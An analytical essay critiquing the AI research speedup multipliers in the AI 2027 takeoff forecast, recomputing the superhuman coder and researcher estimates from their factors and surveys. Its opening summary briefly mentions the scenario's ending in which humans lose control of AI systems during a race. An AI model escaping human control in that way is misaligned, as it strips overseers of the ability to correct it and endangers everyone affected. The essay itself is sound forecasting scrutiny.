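# Critiques of the research speedup multipliers in the AI 2027 takeoff forecast

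## What AI 2027 forecast and what its speedup multiplier measures

On 3 April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario that follows AI development month by month from mid-2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its own AI systems to speed up AI research, and by the end of 2027 it has a system that outperforms the best humans at every cognitive task. The scenario has two endings, which diverge in late 2027. In one, OpenBrain races a Chinese rival and humans lose control of the AIs. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and humans narrowly keep control.

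Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the group after leaving OpenAI in 2024, led the work. He wrote most of the scenario with Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, and Thomas Larsen, who had run an AI policy organisation. Romeo Dean supplied forecasts of computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts in a livelier style.

The group published several research supplements with the story, including two forecasts. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when AI would take over the coding part of AI research. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimated how long it would take to get from that point to superintelligence, with a median of about one year. The research speedup multipliers, which range from 5 to 2,000, come from *Takeoff Forecast*.

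### The story and the forecast

The AI 2027 team mostly wrote the story before working out the takeoff forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland recalled that the team did the timelines and takeoff forecasts late, and that making the story's takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow would have required a lot of rewriting. The takeoff forecast somewhat affected the spacing of the milestones, but Lifland said the two forecasts were otherwise mainly "an explanation of our reasoning". Agreement between the forecast's dates and the story's dates is therefore a weak check on either, since the same people wrote both with much the same intuitions.

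One of the two conditions Kokotajlo and Lifland built into the forecast is that a superhuman coder, the first milestone, exists in March 2027, as it does in the story. Most of the people involved expected it later. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic reported that their own medians were 2030 and 2028, and that three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch arrived at 2033. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI research by AIs speeds up further AI research, had slipped from 2027 to 2028 before publication. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year, and because it would be "annoying to change". He suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome.

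A late superhuman coder would not by itself refute the multipliers, but Lifland thinks it would suggest that the remaining steps will take longer too. Early coding automation would suggest that large gains in capability take little extra compute and few new algorithms, in which case the remaining steps are also likely to be short.

The other condition is that training compute, the computing power used to train a model, stops growing once the superhuman coder arrives, so all further gains must come from software. Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrated on software because its feedback loop is tighter. A lab can use a better algorithm in training almost at once, while a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production. A real lab would keep buying chips, so this condition biases the forecast toward slower progress.

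### Four milestones

AI 2027 defines every milestone by comparison with human researchers. A superhuman coder (SC) is an AI system that would let the company run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, using 5% of its compute budget. Each agent would, on average, finish the coding tasks in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best coder. Speed is measured by the time taken to finish a task, not by how fast the system writes or "thinks", and excludes time spent waiting for experiments. The 5% is roughly the share of compute that AI 2027 expected AI projects to be spending on automated research by then.

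Coding covers building and running experiments. Choosing experiments and drawing the right lessons from the results is a separate skill, which AI 2027 calls research taste, and an SC needs no particular amount of it to qualify. Lifland and Jurkovic guess that the first SC would have at least as much research taste as the median researcher at a leading lab, whereas the takeoff forecast puts it at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's researchers. An SC with more taste would need less improvement to reach the next milestone.

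A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) must pass the same test of 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers, but for the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including research taste.

To define the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), Kokotajlo and Lifland measure skill by the value of a researcher's labour and compare researchers by ratios. If the best researcher at the company is worth *q* median researchers, a SIAR must be worth *q*² of the best researcher, because its margin over the best must be twice the best researcher's margin over the median on a logarithmic scale. With *q* = 3, a SIAR is nine times as good as the company's best human researcher, and it also has the 30-fold speed and 30-fold numbers.

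Artificial superintelligence (ASI) extends the idea to every cognitive task. The comparison is with a whole profession rather than one company's staff, so an ASI has to beat the best professional in each field by twice the margin by which that person beats the field's median professional.

### What the multiplier compares

The AI R&D progress multiplier (from here on, the multiplier) measures how much faster the leading lab makes algorithmic progress with AI than it would without it. If the lab would need N weeks without AI to make the progress it makes in one week with AI, the multiplier is N. Algorithmic progress means getting better at turning a given amount of compute into capable AI, and it includes new paradigms as well as gains in efficiency. In the story, OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, so it makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half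 without AI.

The comparison covers the whole research process, including the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish. This is why the multipliers look small compared with the figures in the milestone definitions. Thirty times as many agents working at 30 times the speed provide 900 times the labour, but an SC provides that labour only in coding, and Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate its multiplier at 5.

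Several things fall outside the multiplier, and growth in compute is the largest. Neither lab in the comparison may scale up by more than about 1%. Since roughly half of past AI progress came from more compute, any given multiplier corresponds to a smaller speedup of AI progress as a whole. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, equate a fourfold gain in algorithmic progress with a roughly twofold gain overall. (The plain average of 4 and 1 is 2.5.)

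The lab without AI may still use models in what the AI 2027 takeoff forecast calls a static role: to generate training data (known as synthetic data), to serve as the large model that a smaller one learns to imitate, or to be the subject of an experiment. Because both labs get these benefits, the multiplier doesn't count them, and it understates AI's total contribution to AI progress.

The multiplier measures speed relative to ordinary human research, so it does not fall as researchers use up the easy ideas, even if absolute progress slows to nothing. The AI Futures Project illustrates this with the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4, which might halve every year under ordinary human research. At a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days until the AIs ran into hard limits. If human researchers would have reached those limits after five to ten years, the AIs would reach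 them after 18 to 37 days.

In the multiplier's definition, the lab without AI has the workforce and compute that OpenBrain would have if past growth had continued with no automation, rather than OpenBrain's actual staff. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that this rule is inelegant, but they adopted it because a company could otherwise raise its multiplier by firing the people its AIs had made redundant. They now call the quantity AI software R&D uplift. A survey that asks a real company's employees how much faster they work with AI therefore measures something slightly different.

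### From multipliers to dates

To get dates, AI 2027 also uses human-only time, which is how long a fixed group of human researchers, with fixed hardware and no AI help, would need to get from one milestone to the next. This quantity is meant to account for easy ideas running out. Dividing human-only time by the multiplier gives calendar time. On AXRP, Lifland gave the example of three years of human work done at five times the speed, which takes three-fifths of a year. In the simulation, though, the multiplier rises steadily between milestones.

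| Milestone | Multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone (median, 80% interval) | Date in the forecast (median, 80% interval) | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 5 | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of 0 years | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| SAR | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 |
| SIAR | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 |
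| ASI | 2,000 | – | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 |

The human-only times span orders of magnitude, up to a million years for the last step, though Kokotajlo and Lifland think that upper end is probably too high. Each multiplier is a single number, and they say they had no time to model uncertainty about it. The date intervals are already wide, and they would be wider if the simulation had varied the multipliers too.

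The AI 2027 story and the forecast differ in places. The story reaches ASI four months before the forecast's median date, and OpenBrain's multiplier at the SC stage is 4 in the story but 5 in the supplement. The story's multiplier then rises to 10 in June 2027, 25 in August and 50 in September. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the dates differ because they kept adjusting their estimates after settling the plot, and they consider the story's dates nearly as plausible as their medians. FutureSearch's panel of outside forecasters expected slower progress. Starting from the same SC in March 2027, the panel put the SAR in October instead of July, and the SIAR a year after the SAR, compared with about four months in the forecast's own simulation.

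### OpenBrain's lead

The AI 2027 scenario depends on one company having a clear lead, and the multipliers make even a short lead decisive. OpenBrain starts three to nine months ahead of its rivals. By August 2027 the Chinese company DeepCent, working from a model that Chinese spies stole in February, is two months behind and has a multiplier of 10 against OpenBrain's 25. The calendar lead, which is the delay before a rival reaches the same milestone, is therefore small. But at a multiplier of 4, two months of research equal eight months of unaided work, and at 25 they equal more than four years. Unless progress is already running out, the capability gap (how much weaker the rival is at one moment) widens even if the calendar lead stays the same. In the AI Futures Project's race ending, DeepCent has fallen to three months behind by November, China offers large concessions for a pause, and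 OpenBrain's leaders persuade the president to refuse because they are winning. With multipliers of 2 or 3, a lead of two or three months would be an ordinary commercial advantage.

Lifland told AXRP that a close race now seems more likely than such a clear lead. The team began writing in early 2024, when OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and assumed that it would stay ahead. The race looked closer as publication approached, but the team left the lead in because changing it would have meant revising the whole story. Lifland said they could perhaps have foreseen the closer race, since OpenAI's early lead came mostly from a head start in using large amounts of compute.

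### The authors' caveats

Kokotajlo and Lifland presented the multipliers as estimates, not measurements. They call the 5 for an SC "just a guess" and say the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. In the scenario, the AI Futures Project warns that the events of 2027 could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland didn't have time to each estimate every takeoff parameter, so they divided the parameters between them, and the result is closer to Kokotajlo's view. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast depends heavily on intuitive judgment, which they consider unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from.

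On 31 December 2025 the forecasters replaced their forecast with a new model. It allows for growth in compute and starts from an easier coding milestone, the automated coder (AC), which could replace a company's whole coding staff but need not be 30 times faster or more numerous. At the time of the AXRP interview, Lifland's median time from an AC to superintelligence was two years. The April 2025 figure was one year, and part of the difference comes from the new model's lower starting point.

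## Recomputing the fivefold speedup for a superhuman coder

The multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder is the product of five guesses about what a lab could do with almost unlimited coding labour. Lifland told AXRP that the team set its multipliers using surveys and its own rough calculations, but this one uses only the calculations, so a reader can recompute it in full.

### Choosing experiments and implementing them

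The calculation depends on separating the implementation of experiments, which an SC does, from choosing and interpreting them, which takes research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to master implementation first, because training data for coding is plentiful and code is easier to evaluate than a research idea. With an SC, elite human scientists would typically still decide what to try, and large teams of AI agents would carry out their plans.

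*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) found support for this division. Owen, of the research organisation Epoch AI, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers, who all expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on tasks such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Some of their accounts implied that AI could take over about half of their working hours. High-level planning took little time but mattered a great deal to a project's productivity. The interviewees were less sure about tasks in between, such as planning an experiment in detail or organising a training run across many machines.

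From an SC's 30-fold speed and 30-fold numbers, Kokotajlo and Lifland put the total speedup of coding at about 100.

Most of that speedup does not carry over to the research as a whole. If coding takes half of a project's time, doing it 100 times faster makes the project only about twice as fast, because the other half takes just as long (an instance of Amdahl's law). The lab as a whole could gain even less. In the forecast's sketch of a typical month, the main training run uses most of the compute and several teams share the rest. Each team does one small training run a week, with even smaller trial runs in between to debug the code. While one team writes code, another team's experiments occupy the chips. If the chips are always busy, faster coding alone only lengthens the queue of experiments.

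The lab therefore has to get more research out of each chip to go five times faster. The five factors are ways of doing that, and the calculation doesn't use the figure of 100.

### The five factors

The largest factor is flexible prioritisation, which Kokotajlo and Lifland expect to speed up research by 1.5 to 3 times. Labs now spread their compute over several projects because no single project can use it all efficiently. While the team wrote code, chips would sit idle or do less important work. A team that normally gets 20% of the compute might go only 1.5 times faster with all of it. With near-instant coding, the team could start each experiment soon after the last one finished and go about five times faster. The lab could then put all its compute behind its best project for a while.

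Concentrating compute in this way does not increase the total number of experiments. If five projects were equally valuable, running one five times faster and pausing the other four would gain nothing. A factor of 1.5 to 3 therefore implies that the best project is 1.5 to 3 times as valuable as the average one. It also requires the human researchers to know which project is best, since an SC need not be especially good at choosing projects.

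Smaller experiments contribute another factor of 1.2 to 2. Some questions need a large experiment, but the lab could save compute by running smaller ones where they would be enough. It could also shift towards research that needs little compute, such as building complicated scaffolds (software that surrounds a model and organises its work).

The forecast gives the same range, 1.2 to 2, for reducing waste. SCs could check each experiment for bugs beforehand, monitor it as it ran, and stop it as soon as the result was clear. They could also use the chips more fully. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that even medium-sized experiments at leading companies commonly run overnight with nobody watching.

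More elaborate experiments contribute a factor of 1.1 to 1.5, because researchers with so much coding labour could test more variables at once or rule out more alternative explanations.

Last, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply by 0.8 to 1 because a lack of diversity among SCs could slow research. The SCs would all be copies of one another, so they might share blind spots, and only the remaining humans could offer a different perspective.

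The table multiplies the factors together, using the geometric midpoint of each range (the square root of the low end times the high end).

| Factor | Range | Geometric midpoint | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritisation | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 | 3.29 |
| Less waste | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 | 5.09 |
| Fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.28 | 6.54 |
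| Lack of diversity | 0.8 to 1 | 0.89 | 5.85 |

The result matches the published total of 5.8. Flexible prioritisation matters most: without it, the total would be 2.8.

Multiplying the low ends of all five ranges gives 1.9, and multiplying the high ends gives 18. Kokotajlo and Lifland report a much narrower 90% interval, from 3.4 to 10. Their interval can be reproduced by treating each range as a 90% interval on a logarithmic scale and assuming the five factors vary independently, so that high values for some tend to offset low values for others. If all five rose and fell together, the interval would be 1.9 to 18. A correlation of 0.5 between every pair would give about 2.4 to 14.

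Kokotajlo and Lifland then settled on 5 after listing considerations on both sides without quantifying them. An SC would also help somewhat with choosing experiments and could build richer training environments, which would improve the models directly, and both effects would raise the figure. The figure could be lower if there are bottlenecks they have not thought of, or if the time people spend thinking and planning holds research back sooner than they expect. They also concede that an extended version of the same method gives an implausible 417 for an SAR.

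### Whether the factors can be multiplied

Multiplying the factors is correct only if each one saves the same proportion of compute regardless of what the others save. That is doubtful here, because several factors describe overlapping savings. For example, if an SC would have stopped a failing experiment a tenth of the way through, shrinking that experiment in advance saves much less compute than if it had run to the end. Fancier experiments may also offset some of the saving from smaller ones, since testing more variables often takes more compute. If smaller experiments and less waste were one saving counted twice, the total would fall from 5.8 to 3.8.

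The forecast also assumes that saving compute speeds up research proportionally, which holds while compute is the only bottleneck. But with a superhuman coder, humans still choose the experiments and interpret the results, and they would have far more of this work each week if research went five times as fast.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) provides some outside evidence on the individual factors. It reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, had replaced every employee, and then asked about four sources of gain that closely match the SC factors. The scenario automates all of a company's research, so the answers should if anything be higher than the gains from an SC.

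| Source of gain (range for the matching SC factor) | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 | Researcher 4 | Researcher 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better prioritisation (1.5 to 3) | 1.2 | About the same as no bugs | 10 to 100 | "Doesn't matter very much" | 1.05 |
| Smaller experiments (1.2 to 2) | 1.05 | More than no bugs | 10 | "Massively speeds things up" | 1.15 to 1.2 |
| No bugs (less waste, 1.2 to 2) | 1.3 | 1.5 to 2 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | 1.05 |
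| Better-designed experiments (fancier experiments, 1.1 to 1.5) | 1.15 | Less than no bugs | 2 to 4 | 2 to 5 | 1.1 to 1.15 |

The answers on prioritisation are the hardest to reconcile with the forecast, because prioritisation is its largest factor and three of the five researchers expected little from it. One view in the interviews was that companies already use their chips very efficiently, especially for large experiments. However, the interview question was slightly different. It concerned better decisions about who gets which resources, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that fast coding would make it worthwhile to concentrate compute in a way that isn't worthwhile today.

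The researchers said that small experiments are limited mainly by coding time, so faster coding would allow many more of them, but that some techniques work only at large scale. One researcher suggested that training on human feedback might not improve GPT-2, although it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4. The researchers also said that companies lose little time to bugs in large experiments, because they often try a smaller version first. The more a lab relies on small experiments, the less waste it has left to remove, and multiplying the separate speedups ignores this overlap.

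The table also casts doubt on the assumption that the factors are independent. Researchers 1 and 5 gave low answers to every question, and Researcher 3 gave high ones throughout. Someone who is too optimistic about one factor is probably too optimistic about the others. The errors in the forecast's own guesses are probably correlated too, in which case the interval of 3.4 to 10 is too narrow even if the central figure is right.

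Forethought's interviewers also asked directly how much faster AI progress would be in their scenario, which helps test whether multiplying the separate answers is sound. Researcher 3 thought 60 years of progress would take three years, a speedup of 20, but that researcher's separate answers multiply to at least 400. For Researcher 5, multiplying gives the lower figure, about 1.5, while the direct answers imply a speedup of 3 to 10. Across the five interviews, Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that the separate answers multiply to a geometric average of 14, compared with about 5 for the direct answers.

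That comparison overstates the problem somewhat. The direct question covered all AI progress, including progress from more compute. Elsewhere in the forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland double the 5 to get a figure for software alone, which narrows the gap to 14 versus 10. Forethought also warns that most of the separate answers described the experimental part of a project, so their product should not be expected to equal the speedup for the whole project. If the SC calculation overshoots by the same proportion as the interview answers did, the 5.8 would shrink to about 4 on the software-only comparison and about 2 on the unadjusted one. Five interviews are too few to settle which is closer, especially as Forethought found the interviewees through its authors' professional networks and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. But a multiplier of 2 to 4 is as defensible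 on this evidence as 5.

### The 15-fold ceiling in the newer model

In August 2026, Lifland gave AXRP another figure for the effect of coding, recalling that unlimited coding labour would produce "15x uplift or something" in the model that replaced the takeoff forecast. That model treats coding and research taste separately, and the calculation holds research taste at today's level and fixes experiment compute, the computing power available for experiments. Even if a lab could write any program instantly, it could run only a limited number of experiments and would choose them no better than before. As the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains, further improvements in coding therefore matter less and less.

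The 15 is a ceiling that no actual coder reaches, so it is not a threefold upward revision of the 5. An SC has a definite speed and number of copies, and how close it would come to the ceiling depends on how far extra coding can make up for scarce compute.

The two figures also come from different kinds of calculation. In the newer model, coding labour and experiment compute jointly determine how many experiments a lab can run, and research taste determines how much each experiment is worth. The older list of factors lacks this structure and separates coding from taste less strictly. For example, it counts stopping an experiment once its result is clear towards the superhuman coder's fivefold speedup, but this involves interpreting results, which Lifland now classes as research taste.

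In its 2026 update, the AI Futures Project estimated that coding would be 20 times faster by the time an AC arrives, or 32 times faster in the full version of the model. These figures describe the speed of software engineering, so they correspond to the 100 in the SC calculation, not the 5.

The newer model's ceiling of 15 is a weak consistency check on the old multiplier of 5. A ceiling below 5 would have contradicted that multiplier, but a ceiling of 15 is consistent with 2 or 10 as well as 5. The ceiling also isn't independent evidence, because the same group built both models and describes some of the newer one's parameters as "intuitive guesses".

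## Recomputing the 25-fold speedup and the larger ones beyond it

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) also chooses and interprets experiments, so people no longer hold up the research and compute becomes the main constraint. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected OpenBrain to own computing power equal to about 10 million H100s (a common AI chip) in 2027. With 5% of it, the company could run 200,000 copies of the SAR, each producing about 400 tokens (word fragments) a second. They count this as 50,000 agents that meet the speed and number requirements in the definition of an SAR.

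The AI 2027 takeoff forecast estimated how much this workforce would speed up research in three ways. A breakdown into factors, like the one for the SC, gave a multiplier of 417. A chain of survey answers gave 26, and a direct survey of lab researchers gave 24. The forecast used 25.

### The rejected breakdown

The breakdown starts from the SC's multiplier of 5 and multiplies it by seven further factors.

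| What an SAR adds | Range | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritisation | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
| Debugging experiment designs and stopping early | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
| Fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.28 |
| Lack of diversity | 0.3 to 1 | 0.55 |
| Better research taste through quantity | 2 to 8 | 4.00 |
| Better research taste through quality | 1.5 to 5 | 2.74 |

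The midpoints multiply to about 74. That makes the SAR's multiplier about 370 if the SC's multiplier is 5, or 430 if it is the unrounded 5.8. The published figure of 417 lies between the two, with a 90% interval from 130 to 1,900. Kokotajlo and Lifland set that figure aside because it "feels too high".

They were probably right, because the breakdown credits the SAR with savings that the SC has already made. Both calculations include flexible prioritisation, for a combined gain of 4.5 times at the midpoints and 9 times at the high ends. In the forecast's own example, giving one team all the compute makes that team only about five times faster, and the lab as a whole would gain that much only if its other projects were worthless.

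The two taste factors contribute a further 11. Without them, the breakdown would give about 34, close to the figure Kokotajlo and Lifland adopted, even though better taste is the main difference between an SAR and an SC.

However, if an estimate is rejected because of its size, the remaining two were kept partly because their answers seemed believable, so their believability is no longer evidence for them. The geometric mean of all three estimates would have been 64.

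### The chain of survey answers

The other two estimates draw on four small surveys.

| Survey | Question | Respondents | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter poll | How much faster would your research go with 10 times the compute? | 185 people | Under 20% faster: 25.6%. More than twice as fast: 36.8%. In between: 37.5% |
| Slack poll | The same question, and how much slower it would go with a tenth of the compute | 6 AI safety researchers | With 10 times the compute: median 1.18 times as fast (1.01 to over 1.5). With a tenth: median 0.6 times as fast (0.2 to 1) |
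| Best-versus-median survey | How much faster would research go if everyone at your company were as good as its best researcher, rather than its median one? | 8 current or former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff | Median 6.25, or 3.25 for research taste alone |
| Lab researcher interviews | How fast would AI progress be with 30 copies of each employee, each 30 times as fast? | 5 current or former researchers at leading companies | About 1.5 to 20 times the current pace, with a geometric average of about 5 |

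The chain begins with a simplified case where a digital copy working 30 times as fast replaces each human researcher. The lab has the same chips as before, so each copy gets a thirtieth of the compute for each day's worth of work. The speedup is therefore 30 multiplied by the fraction of their normal productivity that researchers would keep with a thirtieth of their compute.

Kokotajlo and Lifland asked about having less compute only in the Slack poll, and the median of 0.6 comes from five answers. They counted one answer twice, because the respondent expected no slowdown for theoretical research and half speed for empirical research. They then lowered the 0.6 to 0.4 because they thought researchers at leading companies depend more on compute than the people they had polled. The 0.4 did not come from a respondent at such a company, and it also matters to the dispute over whether chips limit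 the speedup.

Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolate from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth by assuming that each further tenfold cut would again reduce speed to 40% of its previous level. They evaluate their printed formula, 0.4^(log 30 / log 10), as 0.22, but the correct value is 0.26. Multiplying the correct value by 30 gives a speedup of about 7.7. Their value gives 6.6, which they round to 7.

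This slip matters much less than the choice of 0.4. With the poll's actual median of 0.6, the speedup would be 14, and with its lowest answer, 0.2, it would be 2.8. Lifland would raise the 7 to about 10 because AIs don't need to sleep. Kokotajlo would keep it at 7, partly because the poll asked about a tenfold cut in compute and an even larger extrapolation would be hard to trust.

The next step in the chain adds the other 29 copies of each researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this parallel labour multiplies the speedup by 3, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.

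The copies so far are only as good as the employees they replaced, but every SAR matches the best researcher. To estimate what that is worth, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, between November 2024 and March 2025. Before seeing the answers they had guessed that a company of its best researchers would be four times as fast as a company of its median ones. The median answer was 6.25. A real company already employs some of its best people, so they assume that it is halfway there on a logarithmic scale and take the square root, 2.5. (Their summary table calls this "halving".)

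The eight respondents were not a random sample, and the write-up reports only medians, so readers can't tell how much they disagreed. The question was also hard to answer, because people usually judge which colleagues are best by their results, which partly reflect luck and how much compute each person had. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recommends that surveys tracking the automation of AI research define their metric carefully and prioritise managers or productivity researchers over individual contributors.

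The last step is a reduction for lack of diversity, which Kokotajlo and Lifland call a wild guess. They give its range as 0.25 to 0.95 in one place and 0.28 to 0.95 in another, with a midpoint of about 0.5 in both places.

Multiplying 7, 3 and 2.5 gives 52.5, and adjusting for the loss of diversity reduces this to the published 26, with a 90% interval from 8 to 139. Correcting the error in the first step raises the result to about 28. The result would be about 52 with 0.6 instead of 0.4, and about 10 with 0.2.

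### The direct survey

The scenario in Forethought's interviews comes close to describing an SAR. The interviewees estimated how long the company would need to make 3, 10 or 30 years of progress at the normal pace, though some chose other periods.

Several researchers expected different speedups for different amounts of progress. Researcher 1 expected a speedup of 1.5 for three years' worth of progress and 3 for thirty years' worth. Researcher 4 expected 10 for three years' worth but only about 3 for ten. Averaging each person's answers and then averaging across people gives 5.1, which agrees with the published figure of about 5. This single average doesn't show how answers varied with the amount of progress, and it depends heavily on Researcher 3's answer of 20, without which it would be 3.7.

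Kokotajlo and Lifland then double the 5 to get a figure for software alone. This slightly overcorrects, because if the half of progress that comes from compute continues at its normal pace, software has to go nine times faster to make the total five times faster. They also multiply by the same 2.5 as in the chain, because the interviewees imagined copies of every employee rather than of the best one. The published result is 24, with a 90% interval from 5 to 112.

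### Why the two surveys agree

Kokotajlo and Lifland write that the two estimates "surprisingly converged". They agree partly because both include the same factor of 2.5. If the eight friends overestimated the value of the best researchers, both estimates are too high by the same proportion.

The rest depends on an inconsistency. The chain includes a penalty for lack of diversity, but the direct estimate doesn't, although it also replaces copies of a varied workforce with copies of the best researcher. Treating the two estimates alike would make them differ by a factor of about two. Applying the penalty to both would leave the chain at 26 and lower the direct estimate to about 12, while omitting it from both would raise the chain to 52 and leave the direct estimate near 25.

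The estimates differ by a factor of two, which is small given that each one's interval spans more than a factor of ten. But the difference removes the main reason for confidence in 25 in particular, and multipliers of 12 or 50 fit the survey evidence about as well.

Some further evidence was still unpublished when critics first discussed the forecast. In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, in which Steve Newman (2025) argued that the forecast was too aggressive, Lifland said that surveys of researchers at leading companies had heavily informed the multipliers and that a larger, more recent survey had given similar results. Lifland added that the more recent survey was quicker, so its respondents may have been more confused about definitions.

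### From 25 to 250

A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) differs from an SAR only in skill, so its multiplier follows almost directly from its definition. The best-versus-median survey gave a ratio of 3.25 for research taste. Squared, as the definition requires, that ratio makes an SIAR 10.6 times as good as the best researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland round this to 10 and multiply it by the SAR's multiplier of 25 to get 250.

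They use a ratio of 3.25 rather than the 6.25 for all skills because they expect engineering to matter little once SARs exist. This choice has a large effect because the definition squares the ratio. The table shows the SIAR's multiplier for several ratios, with the SAR's multiplier held at 25.

| Best researcher compared with the median | Where the ratio comes from | SIAR multiplier |
|---|---|---|
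| 2 | Illustration | 100 |
| 3.25 | Survey median, research taste only | 264 (published as 250) |
| 4 | Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess before the survey, all skills | 400 |
| 6.25 | Survey median, all skills | 977 |
| 10 | Ryan Greenblatt's estimate, efficiency in using compute | 2,500 |

Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave the last figure in the comments on Newman's post. Whether people rate their best colleagues at 2 or at 10 makes a 25-fold difference to the multiplier.

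### From 250 to 2,000

Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the distance from a SIAR to artificial superintelligence (ASI) in units of the gap between an SAR and a SIAR. Since that gap multiplied research speed by 10, each further unit should do so again. They guess that it takes 0.75 units to reach the required lead in AI research, measured against the whole field instead of OpenBrain's stronger staff, and another 0.5 to extend that lead to every other cognitive task.

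The total of 1.25 units would multiply research speed by 10^1.25, or about 18, giving a multiplier of about 4,400. They reduce the 18 to 8 because they expect research to yield less as AI approaches the limits of intelligence, and 250 times 8 is 2,000. (The text applies the 8 to the SAR, but that would make an ASI slower at research than a SIAR.)

Their reason for the reduction is questionable. The multiplier describes how fast an ASI does research once it exists. If improvements become harder to find, reaching an ASI takes longer, but the resulting ASI is just as capable. Kokotajlo and Lifland already account for this added difficulty when they estimate human-only time, by lengthening the distance to an ASI from 1.25 units to 1.5. However, the 0.5 units for other cognitive tasks may not speed up AI research at all. Counting only the remaining 0.75 units would give a multiplier of about 1,400.

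Another passage in the same forecast implies a larger figure. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest there that the median researcher at a leading company has at least 3 times, and possibly 10 times, the research taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. The definition of an ASI doubles the margin, so that ratio has to be squared too. A ratio of 3 would make an ASI 9 times as good as a SIAR at choosing experiments, for a multiplier of 2,250. A ratio of 10 would make it 100 times as good, for a multiplier of 25,000.

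Newman used the division into 0.75 and 0.5 units as an example of what is wrong with the whole forecast, calling it a "concatenation of intuitive leaps". Each leap depends on the one before, so the final result deserves much less confidence than any single step. Newman was discussing how long the steps would take and had not examined the multipliers closely, but the criticism also applies to them. The 2,000 multiplier incorporates the SAR's 25, the squared survey ratio and the guess of 8, so an error in any of them carries through in full.

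### Headroom above human research taste

A SIAR is by definition about ten times as skilled as the best human researcher, but this doesn't establish that such a system is possible or that tenfold skill would produce tenfold progress on the same chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland think skill can go well beyond tenfold. They expect AIs at the limits of intelligence to be at least 1,000 times better than the best humans at selecting experiments.

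Their argument starts from the spread in ability among human researchers. The best researchers seem far better than the median ones at the same company, who are far better than most people in the field. Ability appears to be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people are many times better than the rest. There is no sign of it levelling off at the top, so it would be a coincidence if the best person alive were at the limit.

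Kokotajlo and Lifland borrow Lindy's law to guess how far away the limit is. This is a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. By analogy, the best possible human might be as far above today's top researchers as those researchers are above their more ordinary peers. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this highly speculative. They suggest that among the people of a thousand or a million Earths, someone might have ten times the research taste of today's best, which is roughly a SIAR's advantage. AIs could go further, because they need not share the human brain's size or way of learning.

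Lindy's law is about how long things last, and it doesn't imply that abilities behave the same way. The result also depends on who the best researcher is compared with. The best is 3.25 times as good as the median researcher at the same company, and going as far again would fall well short of a SIAR. The best is about 10 times as good as the median AI researcher worldwide, and going as far again from there would just reach a SIAR.

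The thousand-Earths argument depends on how ability is distributed. For OpenBrain's staff, the forecast assumes a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of ability follows a bell curve. Assume that the best researcher is one in a thousand and 3.25 times as good as the median. Under a lognormal distribution, a thousand times as many people would produce someone only about 1.9 times as good as today's best, and a million times as many would produce someone about 3 times as good. With the same starting figures, a power law, which has a heavier tail, would give about 4 and 14 times. The tenfold estimate therefore requires a heavier tail than the forecast assumes for OpenBrain's staff. A survey that compares only the best researcher with the median can't establish which distribution is right, because both would fit its results.

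Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite salaries as evidence of large differences in ability. Epoch AI's *Economics of Superstar AI Researchers* estimates that the top researchers may earn over 100 times as much as the average AI postdoc, but calls vastly superior ability the "naive explanation" for this gap. Pay can exaggerate differences in skill when a lot of money depends on one person's decisions. If a researcher directs $1 billion of compute, using it 3% better is worth $30 million.

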